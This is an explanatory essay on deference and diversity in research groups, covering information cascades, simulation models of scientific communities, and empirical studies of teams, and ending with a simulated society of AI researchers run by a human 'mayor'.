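Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about deference among people trying to do good effectively, distinguishes deferring to someone who knows better from deferring to someone with authority. A junior can follow an instruction to work on agenda A and still tell the boss that agenda B looks better. Cotton-Barratt thinks groups reluctant to ask for this kind of obedience tend to pressure people into sharing beliefs instead, which coordinates them less well and damages their judgement more. Kitcher similarly distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, so a junior can work on agenda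 A without believing it is the better one.

A junior researcher should also know which parts of an argument they are taking on trust. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, compares this to writing a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. A user who hasn't yet proved a step can type "sorry", and Lean will accept the step for now and check the rest. Mia might understand why A would reduce the danger from AI but take it on trust that A's methods will work on larger models. She can still work on A, and she knows she should reconsider if the methods fail on larger models.

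In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo pointed out that experience improves people's opinions except where their whole community is wrong, when more experience makes their opinions worse. Members of the community won't notice, because they share the error. David Manheim added that when people's errors are correlated, it can be worth consulting outsiders even if they are slightly less accurate on average. This gives Mia a reason to ask somebody outside the group about A before she commits several years to it.

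### How an information cascade starts

Suppose the thirteen members choose between A and B one at a time, each seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. A and B are equally likely to be the better agenda, and each member has one private piece of evidence, such as a small experiment, that points to the better agenda 60% of the time. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens if everyone reasons correctly.

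1. The first member has only their own evidence and follows it, so the others can tell what it was.
2. The second member makes the same choice if their evidence agrees. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and the second member tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both chose A, the third member should choose A too, even with evidence for B. The first choice reveals one piece of evidence for A, and the second probably reveals another, though it may have been a coin toss. Taking everything into account, the third member should put the chance that A is better at 53%.
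4. The fourth member knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third member starts again like the first.

An information cascade is a run of choices in which each person copies earlier ones and ignores their own evidence. There is a 76% chance that one has started after two choices, and a 94% chance after four. If each piece of evidence is right with probability p, a cascade settles on the worse option with probability

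(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With p = 0.6, this is 37%. Someone working alone would be wrong 40% of the time, so seeing the others' choices hardly helps. If the thirteen members voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only 23% of the time.

If the first two members chose A and the other eleven copied them, a visitor who finds all thirteen working on A should be only 63% confident that A is better, because the copied choices add no evidence. A cascade that rests on so little evidence is also easy to break. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public result slightly weaker than one member's private evidence is enough to make the next member use their own evidence again.

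### When the senior researcher chooses first

If a senior member chooses first and has slightly better evidence than the rest, right 61% of the time, every other member should follow, even against their own evidence. The group then relies on one person's evidence and is right 61% of the time, which is worse than the 63% it could expect if the senior member knew no more than anyone else. The senior member would have to be right 77% of the time to be as reliable as a majority of thirteen independent members.

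A group can reduce this problem by asking its senior members to speak last. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts have a similar practice. This order alone doesn't prevent cascades, since two juniors can start one before anyone senior has spoken. But a much better informed person who speaks later can break the cascade, because they have reason to trust their own evidence over the crowd.

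Hiding the early choices also helps. If the first five members choose without knowing what the others chose, the majority is right 68% of the time, and later members have five independent choices as evidence.

A little stubbornness also helps the group choose the better agenda. If the second member follows their own evidence instead of tossing a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, they are no more likely to choose wrongly, and their choice is more informative to everyone else. The chance that the group settles on the worse agenda falls from 37% to 34%.

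The model leaves out conversation. Members of a real group can explain their choices, and if they all share their evidence, it accumulates and the group becomes more accurate. Cascades are therefore a bigger danger when people see only each other's decisions, such as when a student notices which agendas the best-known researchers have joined.

### Refusing to follow as a form of cooperation

In laboratory experiments, many people don't join cascades. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, review studies where participants take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is using. Each privately sees one ball from the urn and hears the earlier guesses. In the first such experiment, when a participant's own ball conflicted with the evidence as a whole, 26% of guesses followed the ball. In a later study, professional market traders went against the cascade 51% of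 the time and students 39%. The two groups earned similar amounts.

The standard theory treats people who refuse to follow others as irrational, although their mistakes happen to help the group. Rich and Liu suggest that refusing to follow is a form of cooperation. They simulated ten people guessing in turn, each with private evidence that was right two-thirds of the time. If the third person used only their own evidence and ignored the earlier guesses, their accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. But the fifth to tenth people each became 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate, and their combined gain of 14 points was twice the third person's loss.

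This resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If people guess repeatedly and take turns going third, each can expect to gain more from the others' independence than they lose through their own. The argument fails if the loss always falls on the same person.

A research group may not get enough repetition for this to work, since its members change agendas only every few years. But they can cooperate more easily by telling each other what they think. In the experiments, a guess both reveals evidence and determines the guesser's pay, so being informative can cost money. Mia, however, can tell the group that her own reading favours B and still work on A. Rich and Liu also suggest several rounds of sharing opinions or evidence before anyone acts, and rewards for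 dissenters.

### When sharing results can hurt

Zollman (2007) found in simulations that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. Sharing every result therefore carries a risk, even though it would give people the evidence they lack in a cascade. The scientists in these simulations choose between methods whose success rates they learn by trying them, as in the bandit problems described earlier. If a good method has an unlucky start and everyone hears about it, they may all stop using it, and then nobody finds out that the early results were misleading.

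Suppose agenda A's experiments are known to work half the time, and B's work 55% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Twelve researchers each run ten experiments on B and will abandon it if fewer than half of the results they see are successful. If they pool all 120 results, there is about a 12% chance that all twelve abandon B. If they share results only within three teams of four, each team has about a 21% chance of abandoning B, but the chance that all three do is only about 1%. Separate teams slow the group down, however, since about half the time at least one team will have moved to the worse agenda. Zollman also found this trade-off between reliability and speed.

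Research on stomach ulcers is a well-known example of what can go wrong. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no sign of bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be largely right.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that limiting communication in the model helps mainly when learning is hard, because there are few researchers, little data or only a small difference between the options. In the example above, if B's experiments worked 65% of the time instead of 55%, the chance that all twelve abandoned it after sharing everything would be well below 0.1%. Isolating the teams would then only slow them down. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a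 robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

A small group working on a slow and ambiguous problem may be in the situation where Zollman's effect occurs, but it has no good way of checking. Limiting communication would also deprive the group of much of the mentoring and error-checking that made following a senior attractive. A safer policy is to share results freely but commit a few people to B for a fixed period, whatever the early results. However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that measures that keep a community diverse can also delay agreement on a good theory.

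*The Mix Matters*, a simulation study of disagreement among scientists, gives another reason to separate what people believe from what they work on. It found that when scientists moved their beliefs towards those of their colleagues, research suffered only if they also pursued whatever currently seemed most likely to be true. Mia can let the senior researcher change her mind about A without much harm to the group, as long as somebody still works on B.

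### Copying success

A junior who can't judge the arguments may follow the person whose work seems to be going best. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, April 2026) tested this strategy in 2,301 simulations. Each had between 20 and 200 simulated scientists, who collected data about an artificial world and built theories of it as small neural networks. The scientists could copy parts of each other's theories, and how strongly they preferred to copy theories that seemed successful varied between simulations.

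The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the artificial world. The theories nearly always looked better than they were, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. When the scientists had a stronger preference for copying apparent success, their theories looked better on average, but the theories' actual quality hardly changed. The worst quarter of theories improved and the best quarter got worse.

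| Group of theories | Correlation between copying success and actual quality |
| --- | --- |
| Worst quarter | +0.36 |
| All theories, on average | −0.05 |
| Best quarter | −0.57 |

Copying led the scientists to hold more similar theories and so explore fewer alternatives. It also spread theories that fitted the existing data too closely and predicted new data badly. When Louis and Dubova searched for the social habits that made theories look best, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

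Following a successful senior researcher could therefore improve a weak junior's work but lower the group's best result. The loss matters more if solving the problem takes one excellent idea. The simulations are only a rough guide to real groups, since every scientist in a given run had the same habits and could hold only one theory at a time. Louis and Dubova accept that the results depend heavily on how they built the artificial world.

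Juniors also determine which styles of research survive, because some of them later run their own groups. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, some cautious and some risk-taking. Cautious projects succeeded 80% of the time and earned one unit of credit. Risky projects succeeded less often but earned more. In each round an old laboratory closed, and a student from a laboratory with a lot of credit opened a new one in the same style.

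This process favoured risk-takers more than their average returns would suggest. When a risky success earned ten units, the two styles took over equally often, even though a risky project earned 0.5 units on average and a cautious one 0.8. A few risk-takers did extremely well, and their students got the new laboratories. Stronger competition for places helped risk-takers further.

Whether cautious or risky research won out depended partly on whether students could continue their supervisor's success. For example, a student can carry on a supervisor's work cataloguing newts, but a student of Einstein can't count on finding another theory of relativity. When a risky success earned seven units and students of risk-takers had to find new ideas, cautious research tended to take over. If students could inherit their supervisor's success rate, risk-taking usually won.

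O'Connor offers the model as a possible explanation for cautious science and doesn't claim to have measured the effect. Still, the model gives Mia a reason to ask whether the senior researcher succeeded through a method, which she can learn, or through one bold guess that turned out well. In the second case, working on the same agenda may not give her similar results.

### Evidence on famous scientists

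Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their research areas with similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area, while the number of papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8% on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

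Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive. Few of the stars could block rivals through control of grants or journals when they died, so many outsiders may have thought the area belonged to someone else. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered if the star's collaborators were closely connected or held influential positions. The study doesn't show that these fields would have done better without their stars, who had often built them. It also measures outsiders' choices more directly than those of a star's own juniors, though the fall in collaborators' output suggests how much they had depended on the star.

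Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how a famous author's name affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior colleague. All reviewers received the same text, but some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. Among reviewers whose invitations had not named an author, the share recommending rejection was as follows.

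| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection |
| --- | --- |
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| No name | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

This gap is very large for reviewers who had the whole paper, even though they might reasonably trust a Nobel laureate more on details that are hard to check. The experiment used only one paper. Its reviewers also had no personal reason to please Smith, whereas a junior researcher may need a reference from the senior colleague whose proposal is under discussion.

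Neither study covers junior staff in AI safety groups, and the evidence about them is mostly anecdotal. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field whose members often work, live and socialise together, which can let a few ideas dominate. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics complained that the many new interpretability trainees kept reinventing existing methods.

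None of this shows why the trainees chose interpretability. They may have followed famous researchers, or been convinced by the arguments, as several of the experts McLean interviewed were. They may also have chosen it because it offered more mentors and jobs.

Training programmes are well placed to measure how much mentors influence junior researchers' views of which agendas can succeed. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Such a programme could ask trainees to estimate the prospects of several agendas before they meet their mentors and again at the end. If trainees moved towards their mentor's estimates whichever agenda the mentor favoured, that would be good evidence of influence, but not necessarily of blind deference, because mentors also teach. Asking trainees to explain their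 new estimates would help to distinguish deference from learning. Assigning some trainees to mentors at random would show how much of the agreement comes from people choosing mentors they already agree with.

### When a leader moves a whole team

Senior researchers can also use their influence to make a group's work more varied. Kitcher's laboratory head, for example, could open up a neglected agenda by moving several people to it at once.

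Suppose 30 people work on agenda A, which has a ceiling of 0.5, and nobody works on agenda B, which has a ceiling of 0.3. Everyone agrees on these numbers. At most one of the agendas can succeed, and each follows the S-shaped return function described earlier, reaching its ceiling at 18 people. A therefore has 12 more people than it can use. As in Kitcher's story of the chemists, everyone wants a prize that goes to a randomly chosen person on the successful agenda.

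Each person on A has a 1.7% chance of the prize (0.5/30). Someone who moved to B alone would have only about a 0.3% chance, because one person raises B's chance of success to less than 1% of its maximum. So nobody moves, although everyone can see that A is overcrowded.

If one laboratory head controls 12 of the 30 people and moves them all to B, B's chance of success rises from zero to 22%. A's chance stays at 50%, so the total chance of success rises from 50% to 72%. The laboratory's own chance of winning the prize rises from 20% to 22%, so even a selfish head would make the move.

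But each of the twelve now has a reason to return to A. A member who stays on B has a 1.9% chance of the prize, while one who went back would have about 2.6%, because only 18 people are left on A. The plan works only if the head can keep the team together, through authority, loyalty or a promise to share the credit. Cotton-Barratt's second kind of deference is useful here, because the team members have to follow the plan but don't have to believe that B is the best place for them.

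A head's power to move the whole team can also make matters worse. A head who wrongly thinks agenda B is hopeless can take all twelve people off it in a day, whereas if the twelve had decided separately, a few might have stayed. And if the head moves the team whenever a new idea becomes fashionable, no agenda will keep its critical mass for long. The case for following a leader is therefore strongest when an agenda needs many people at once and the leader has agreed in advance how long the team will stay.

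### Getting independent estimates

The simplest protection is for everyone to write down their estimates before any discussion. For each agenda, Mia would estimate its ceiling and how quickly it would improve with more people. She would give one set of numbers based on her own reading and another that accounts for her colleagues' opinions, and note which steps of the argument she is taking on trust. The group would then reveal all the answers at once.

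Probability estimates are better than votes. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades generally disappear when people can choose from a continuous range, because even a small difference in evidence then changes what they do. Suppose two members have revealed evidence for A, in the earlier example where each piece is right 60% of the time. A third member would vote for A whatever their own evidence showed. If they gave a probability that A is better instead, it would be 77% if their evidence supported A and only 60% if it didn't, so the next person could tell which way that evidence pointed.

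After revealing their estimates, the members discuss their reasons, with the most junior speaking first, and then write a second set of estimates. The group should base its decision on the second set, which can take account of everyone's evidence, but keep the first. If all the juniors have moved to the senior researcher's figure and none can name the argument that persuaded them, the group should give their agreement little weight.

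Written estimates won't be independent if Mia already knows what her supervisor wants to see. Collecting them anonymously helps a little, though in a group of thirteen, people may guess who wrote what. Having someone other than her supervisor decide whether to renew her contract probably helps more. The group can also ask newcomers for their first estimates in the week they arrive, before they know which camp favors which answer.

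## Do diverse teams and laboratories do better research?

Collecting independent estimates is worth the effort only if a group gains from members who think differently. Many researchers have studied whether diverse groups do better, but they have meant different things by diversity. Some studied expertise, such as the fields members trained in or the methods they know, and others studied demographic background, such as sex or ethnicity. A few studied beliefs, including beliefs about what will work. A laboratory can also pursue diverse agendas, whatever its members know or believe.

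These kinds of diversity don't always go together, so a study of one is weak evidence about another. The twelve researchers might all have the same degree and still split into two camps, while a chemist, a statistician and a philosopher might all think only agenda A can work.

### Random teams against the best individuals

The best-known theoretical argument for diversity concerns problem-solving methods. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search around a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated solver has a list of three distances. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher. Otherwise it looks four steps ahead, then eleven, and stops when none of the three offers an improvement.

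Team members take turns. The first searches until stuck, the next starts from that point, and they keep going round until nobody can improve on the result. The team can therefore get stuck only where every member would.

If the distances run from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible lists. Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the best with a team drawn at random. The table shows the average value each team reached over 50 trials.

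| Team size and longest distance | Team of the best | Random team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten members, 12 steps | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Twenty members, 12 steps | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Ten members, 20 steps | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The random teams won because the best solvers used similar distances and got stuck in the same places. However, the solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing at random barely lowers a team's average ability when the worst candidate is nearly as good as the best, which is rarely true of applicants for a research post.

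Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no solver can always find the best solution alone, that from any worse solution at least one solver can find an improvement, and that one solver is better than the rest. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected.

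Thompson's example uses six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls of the die produce a team of fifty that almost certainly includes all six solvers, who together always reach the best solution. A second team consists of the best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls. These will all be copies of the single best solver, so the team gets stuck wherever that solver does. The theorem amounts to the claim that the first team beats the second. This is true, but employers don't have to choose between a varied staff and fifty copies of one person.

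Thompson also reproduced the simulation but attributed the result to randomness. Teams built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Hong and Page's measure of diversity may partly explain this, since it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though they contain the same distances.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend the simulation but not the conclusions many people have drawn from it. In their version, a random team of nine beat the nine best solvers on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. They also cite later work in which some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, which contradicts Thompson's explanation.

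Grim and colleagues object that the "best" solvers are lucky, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. When every point has a random value, success on one problem doesn't predict success on another. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers had both 4 and 12 in their lists, and on the next, none of the best nine had either. When Grim and colleagues made nearby points similar in value, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

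A more important assumption for a divided research group is that Hong and Page's solvers all recognise an improvement as soon as they see it. If camp 1 handed its work on agenda A to camp 2, camp 2 might not see any progress in it. The model covers people who use different methods but agree about results, which is nearly the opposite of two camps that draw different conclusions from the same results.

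### Mavericks and followers

Scientists can also differ in how they decide what to work on next. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) studied this with a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach to a topic, meaning a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches are next to each other. The height of a square represents the significance of what a scientist would find there. Most of the grid is flat, with nothing important to discover, but there are two hills.

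The simulated scientists start on the plain and know nothing about squares that nobody has visited. Weisberg and Muldoon gave each scientist one of three rules. "Controls" ignore everybody else and climb when they come to a slope. "Followers" move to the best neighbouring square that somebody has already visited. "Mavericks" prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited.

Mavericks seemed to do far better than controls or followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took an average of 6,075 rounds, and ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches that the community explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck. They thought the ideal community would have a few mavericks among many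 followers, because unconventional research probably costs more.

Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, tested the argument about cost by making each maverick's move ten times as expensive as a follower's. Communities of only mavericks still did best in most cases. Communities that mixed mavericks and followers did better only when resources were extremely scarce.

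*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) shows that these results depended partly on programming errors in the original code. On the plain, the controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers should have moved to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally good. A lone follower on the plain would therefore move back and forth between two squares forever. The mavericks appeared to help the followers largely because this error had stopped the followers from making progress.

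With the errors corrected, communities of 100 scientists always found both peaks.

| Rule | Average rounds to find both peaks | Share of significant approaches explored after 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Controls | 42 | 67% |

The scientists who ignored everyone else now did best on both measures. Alexander and colleagues counted the followers' discoveries separately. A community of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant approaches when working alone, and those followers explored only 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so the whole improvement came from the mavericks' own work.

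They then tried a more complicated landscape, where a scientist holds a long list of beliefs and the value of each belief depends on several others. Copying colleagues' successful changes made progress much faster if these dependencies were regular, but did no good if they were random, because a change that helped one scientist could hurt another who believed different things. Nobody knows in advance which kind of landscape a real topic resembles.

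In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015), Thoma changed the assumptions of earlier models and found that a mixture of strategies can still be best. Thoma thought it unrealistic to assume that followers simply repeat published work, or that scientists know only about the approaches immediately next to their own. In Thoma's model, "extractors" do something new that is close to the best existing discovery, and "explorers" move as far as they can from others' work.

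When scientists could move only one square at a time, communities made up only of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, forty explorers had found 15% of the total significance, compared with 8% for an equal mixture of explorers and extractors. But once scientists could see and move at least three squares, mixed communities did best, because extractors could see what explorers had found and reach it. Mixed communities were also more consistent. With a range of ten squares, the standard deviation of the results after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone, compared with 3.1 when 40% of the community were explorers.

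With that range, an extractor discovered more than four times as much as an explorer. A laboratory that judged its members by their individual output would therefore get rid of the explorers and do worse. Thoma suggests that the prestige and grants available for novel work may keep explorers in science. A small group can easily meet Thoma's condition that people know about each other's work. Moving between topics is harder, as the pivot penalty shows.

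None of these landscape models contains a disagreement like the one between the two camps. In the models, a scientist who tries an approach immediately learns its true significance, and everyone else accepts the result. The scientists differ in how adventurous they are, not in what they believe about the approaches.

### Evidence from publication records

Studies of real teams mostly use the author lists of papers. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced earlier work, using the disruption index:

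D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, D is 0.4. A value near 1 means that later researchers used the paper instead of the work it cites, and a negative value means that those who used the paper mostly used the earlier work too.

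Wu, Wang and Evans found that as team size increased from one to fifty, papers dropped by 70 percentiles in disruption, patents by 30 and software by 50. Most of the effect remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, so it doesn't just reflect which scientists prefer small teams. But people may join small teams for one kind of project and large teams for another.

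The disruption index has serious problems. The more references a paper cites, the more likely it is that later papers citing it will also cite one of those references, which raises b and lowers D even if the paper is just as original. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2023) found that, once they accounted for such effects, the link between team size and disruption was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more. Missing data also distort the index. If a database has no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as it has a citation. Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed much of an apparent long-term decline in disruption to such records.

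Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans (2022) found in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* that more hierarchical teams, in which a smaller share of members led the research, produced less novel work. This work attracted more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. They used 89,575 scientists' own reports of what they had done on a paper to work out who had led the research and who had supported it, then estimated the share of leaders on about 16.4 million other papers. The pattern also appeared when the same person worked on flat and hierarchical teams of the same size.

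Team size and hierarchy are not kinds of diversity. A small or flat team may give a dissenter more influence, but its members can still agree about everything. Hierarchy within a paper's team also differs from hierarchy in a laboratory, where one person may choose the agendas and then let each project team run itself.

*Expertise diversity of teams predicts originality and long-term impact in science and technology* (Zheng, Li and Wang, 2022) compared team members' earlier careers to measure how varied their expertise was, using 23 million papers and 4 million patents. Teams with more varied expertise produced more original work. They had no significant advantage in citations after two or five years but a substantial one after ten. A group that judged a mixed team by its early citations might therefore close it too soon, and a group with only three years to solve a problem may never see that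 later advantage.

Bedoor AlShebli, Talal Rahwan and Wei Lee Woon (2018) analysed more than 9 million papers by 6 million scientists. After matching similar papers, they found that those by ethnically diverse teams received 10.6% more citations. This doesn't show that diversity improved the research. Authors with different backgrounds may have contacts in more places, so more people may hear about their papers. A well-funded laboratory may also both attract applicants from many countries and do better work.

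In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) measured success by whether findings replicated, which is a better measure than citations. They compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes with the results of a separate programme of automated experiments. Claims made in a single paper agreed with the experiments 19% more often than chance, and claims made in several papers did so 45.5% more often than chance.

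Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those from independent teams with varied methods were more likely to replicate than those from centralised communities, where the same authors appeared on many papers and used similar methods. This comparison is observational, since the communities formed on their own, but fame alone can't explain the difference because the results of the automated experiments don't depend on who is well known.

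Danchev and colleagues' result suggests that a group should consider who tests a claim as well as how many times it is tested. For agenda A, one replication by a member of camp 2 using a different method could be more informative than several more results from camp 1.

### Whole laboratories

Author lists are a poor guide to how a laboratory divides its work. A laboratory may run five projects with separate teams, so each paper looks uniform even though the laboratory is varied. Author lists also miss failed work that goes unpublished. If a laboratory spends two years on agenda B and publishes nothing about it, someone reading its papers would think it had only worked on agenda A.

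Annamaria Conti and Christopher Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, avoided part of this problem by identifying the people who worked in the laboratories of MIT's biology department between 1966 and 2000, including those who had not published. They related the number and type of staff to each laboratory's papers. Larger laboratories published more, but the type of staff also mattered. Postdoctoral researchers who had won their own fellowships contributed more than those who depended on the laboratory's money.

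Fellowship winners may simply be better scientists, or may choose better laboratories. All the laboratories belonged to one elite department. The study measured career stage and funding, so it can show which positions are associated with more papers, but not whether a laboratory should run one agenda or several.

In *Group heterogeneity increases the risks of large group size*, Jonathon Cummings and colleagues (2013) counted the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each additional member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. Cummings and colleagues suggest that diversity works better in smaller, more cohesive units.

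Coordination is a plausible reason. Members from different fields have to learn each other's terms and standards of evidence, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from six in a group of four to 66 in a group of twelve. Hong and Page themselves warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust. Their simulated solvers have none of these problems, since they share their results perfectly and without effort.

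None of these studies of publications and laboratories measured disagreement about tractability. Researchers would have to ask the members of many laboratories how likely each agenda was to succeed, record who then worked on what, and follow the projects that failed as well as those that led to papers. With enough laboratories, they could compare divided and united groups that had similar people and budgets. Even then, any difference might be due more to the subjects people tend to disagree about than to the disagreement itself.

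### When team members hold different beliefs

Experiments can separate the effect of a team's composition from the reasons people joined it. Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag (2013) randomly assigned business students to teams that started small companies, after fixing how many women each team would have. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than male-dominated teams. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including learning and conflict, and found no support for any of them. This is good evidence about gender in student businesses, but we can infer little from it about research agendas.

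In the experiment closest to a dispute about what will work, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and that part made the wrong candidate look best. A group could identify the right one only by combining what its members knew.

Groups whose members all began by favouring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups whose members began with different favourites did significantly better, even when nobody favoured the right candidate, and better still when one person did. Disagreement seems to have made people discuss the information more fully.

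This supports letting people argue before they agree, but the benefit may be smaller for the twelve researchers because they have already shared their evidence. The students also had all the information they needed between them, whereas discussion can't reveal an agenda's ceiling if nobody has the evidence yet.

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found a similar advantage outside the laboratory. They inferred Wikipedia editors' political leanings from the articles they worked on. Articles by a balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing editors had higher quality than those by politically uniform teams. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared for scientific ones. The mixed teams had longer and more focused debates and relied more on Wikipedia's rules.

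Wikipedia editors chose which articles to edit, so articles that attracted both sides may also have attracted more attention. Editors can often settle an argument by consulting a source or describing both views. A research group that disagrees about two agendas can describe both in a paper, but it still has to decide which one the next person will work on.

Disagreement can also do harm. Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn (2012) combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. Groups with more personal conflict, or more conflict over who should do what, tended to perform worse. Conflict over the content of the work was not strongly related to performance overall, but the relationship was more favourable in studies where this conflict was less closely tied to personal conflict. In a research group, disagreement about the work may be hard to separate from personal conflict, because an argument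 about whether B can work can easily also be an argument about whether three colleagues are wasting their careers.

In theory, varied beliefs may help a group catch its mistakes, but this doesn't follow from independence alone. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines a supposed proof that agreement among more independent experts is always more reliable. Wright shows that the proof is circular because it assumes, in effect, that less independent experts agree more often only about false claims.

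Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, and two researchers each accept 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The table shows how often a hypothesis is true when both accept it.

| How the two researchers' judgements are related | Chance that a hypothesis both accept is true |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 94% |
| Always the same about false hypotheses, otherwise independent | 76% |
| Always the same about true hypotheses, otherwise independent | 95% |

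Researchers can share insights and still check each other's work well, but not if they make the same mistakes. Wright argues that a group with more diverse viewpoints can criticise a hypothesis in more ways, so it is less likely to accept the hypothesis by mistake. This works only if each critic knows enough to find real faults. Someone in camp 2 adds a useful viewpoint if they have read the papers on A, but not if they dismiss the agenda without reading them.

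### Varying the rules for AI researchers

Someone running a population of AI researchers can come close to rerunning ten years of science with different rules, which a funder can't do. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, which has about ten thousand AI researchers. A few hundred are principal investigators, who keep a lasting identity and a record of their work, and each directs a group of other agents once a project has funding. The principal investigators belong to laboratories that compete for computing power.

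1. A human "mayor" announces a topic, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which laboratories to invite.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or declines with a written argument against doing the work.
3. Three AI judges score every proposal independently. One considers whether the method supports the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is a bold bet worth taking.
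4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the budget runs out.

The mayor can change the judges, the budget, and the mix of principal investigators, but never tells an investigator what to study. Some investigators are mavericks or followers, as in the landscape models, and others are sceptics, who propose to replicate or refute earlier results. Sceptics never exchange messages with the people whose work they check.

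In the first few rounds, the laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen became projects. The mayor had asked for better ways to pretrain language models but had not suggested a method. The society converged on "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch.

An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether to count the computing power used to train the small model. A laboratory that had not worked on the paper then rebuilt the whole procedure and counted it. This laboratory found a gain more than twice as large, reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Several other laboratories tested the claim without communicating with each other, and they didn't all reach the same answer. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

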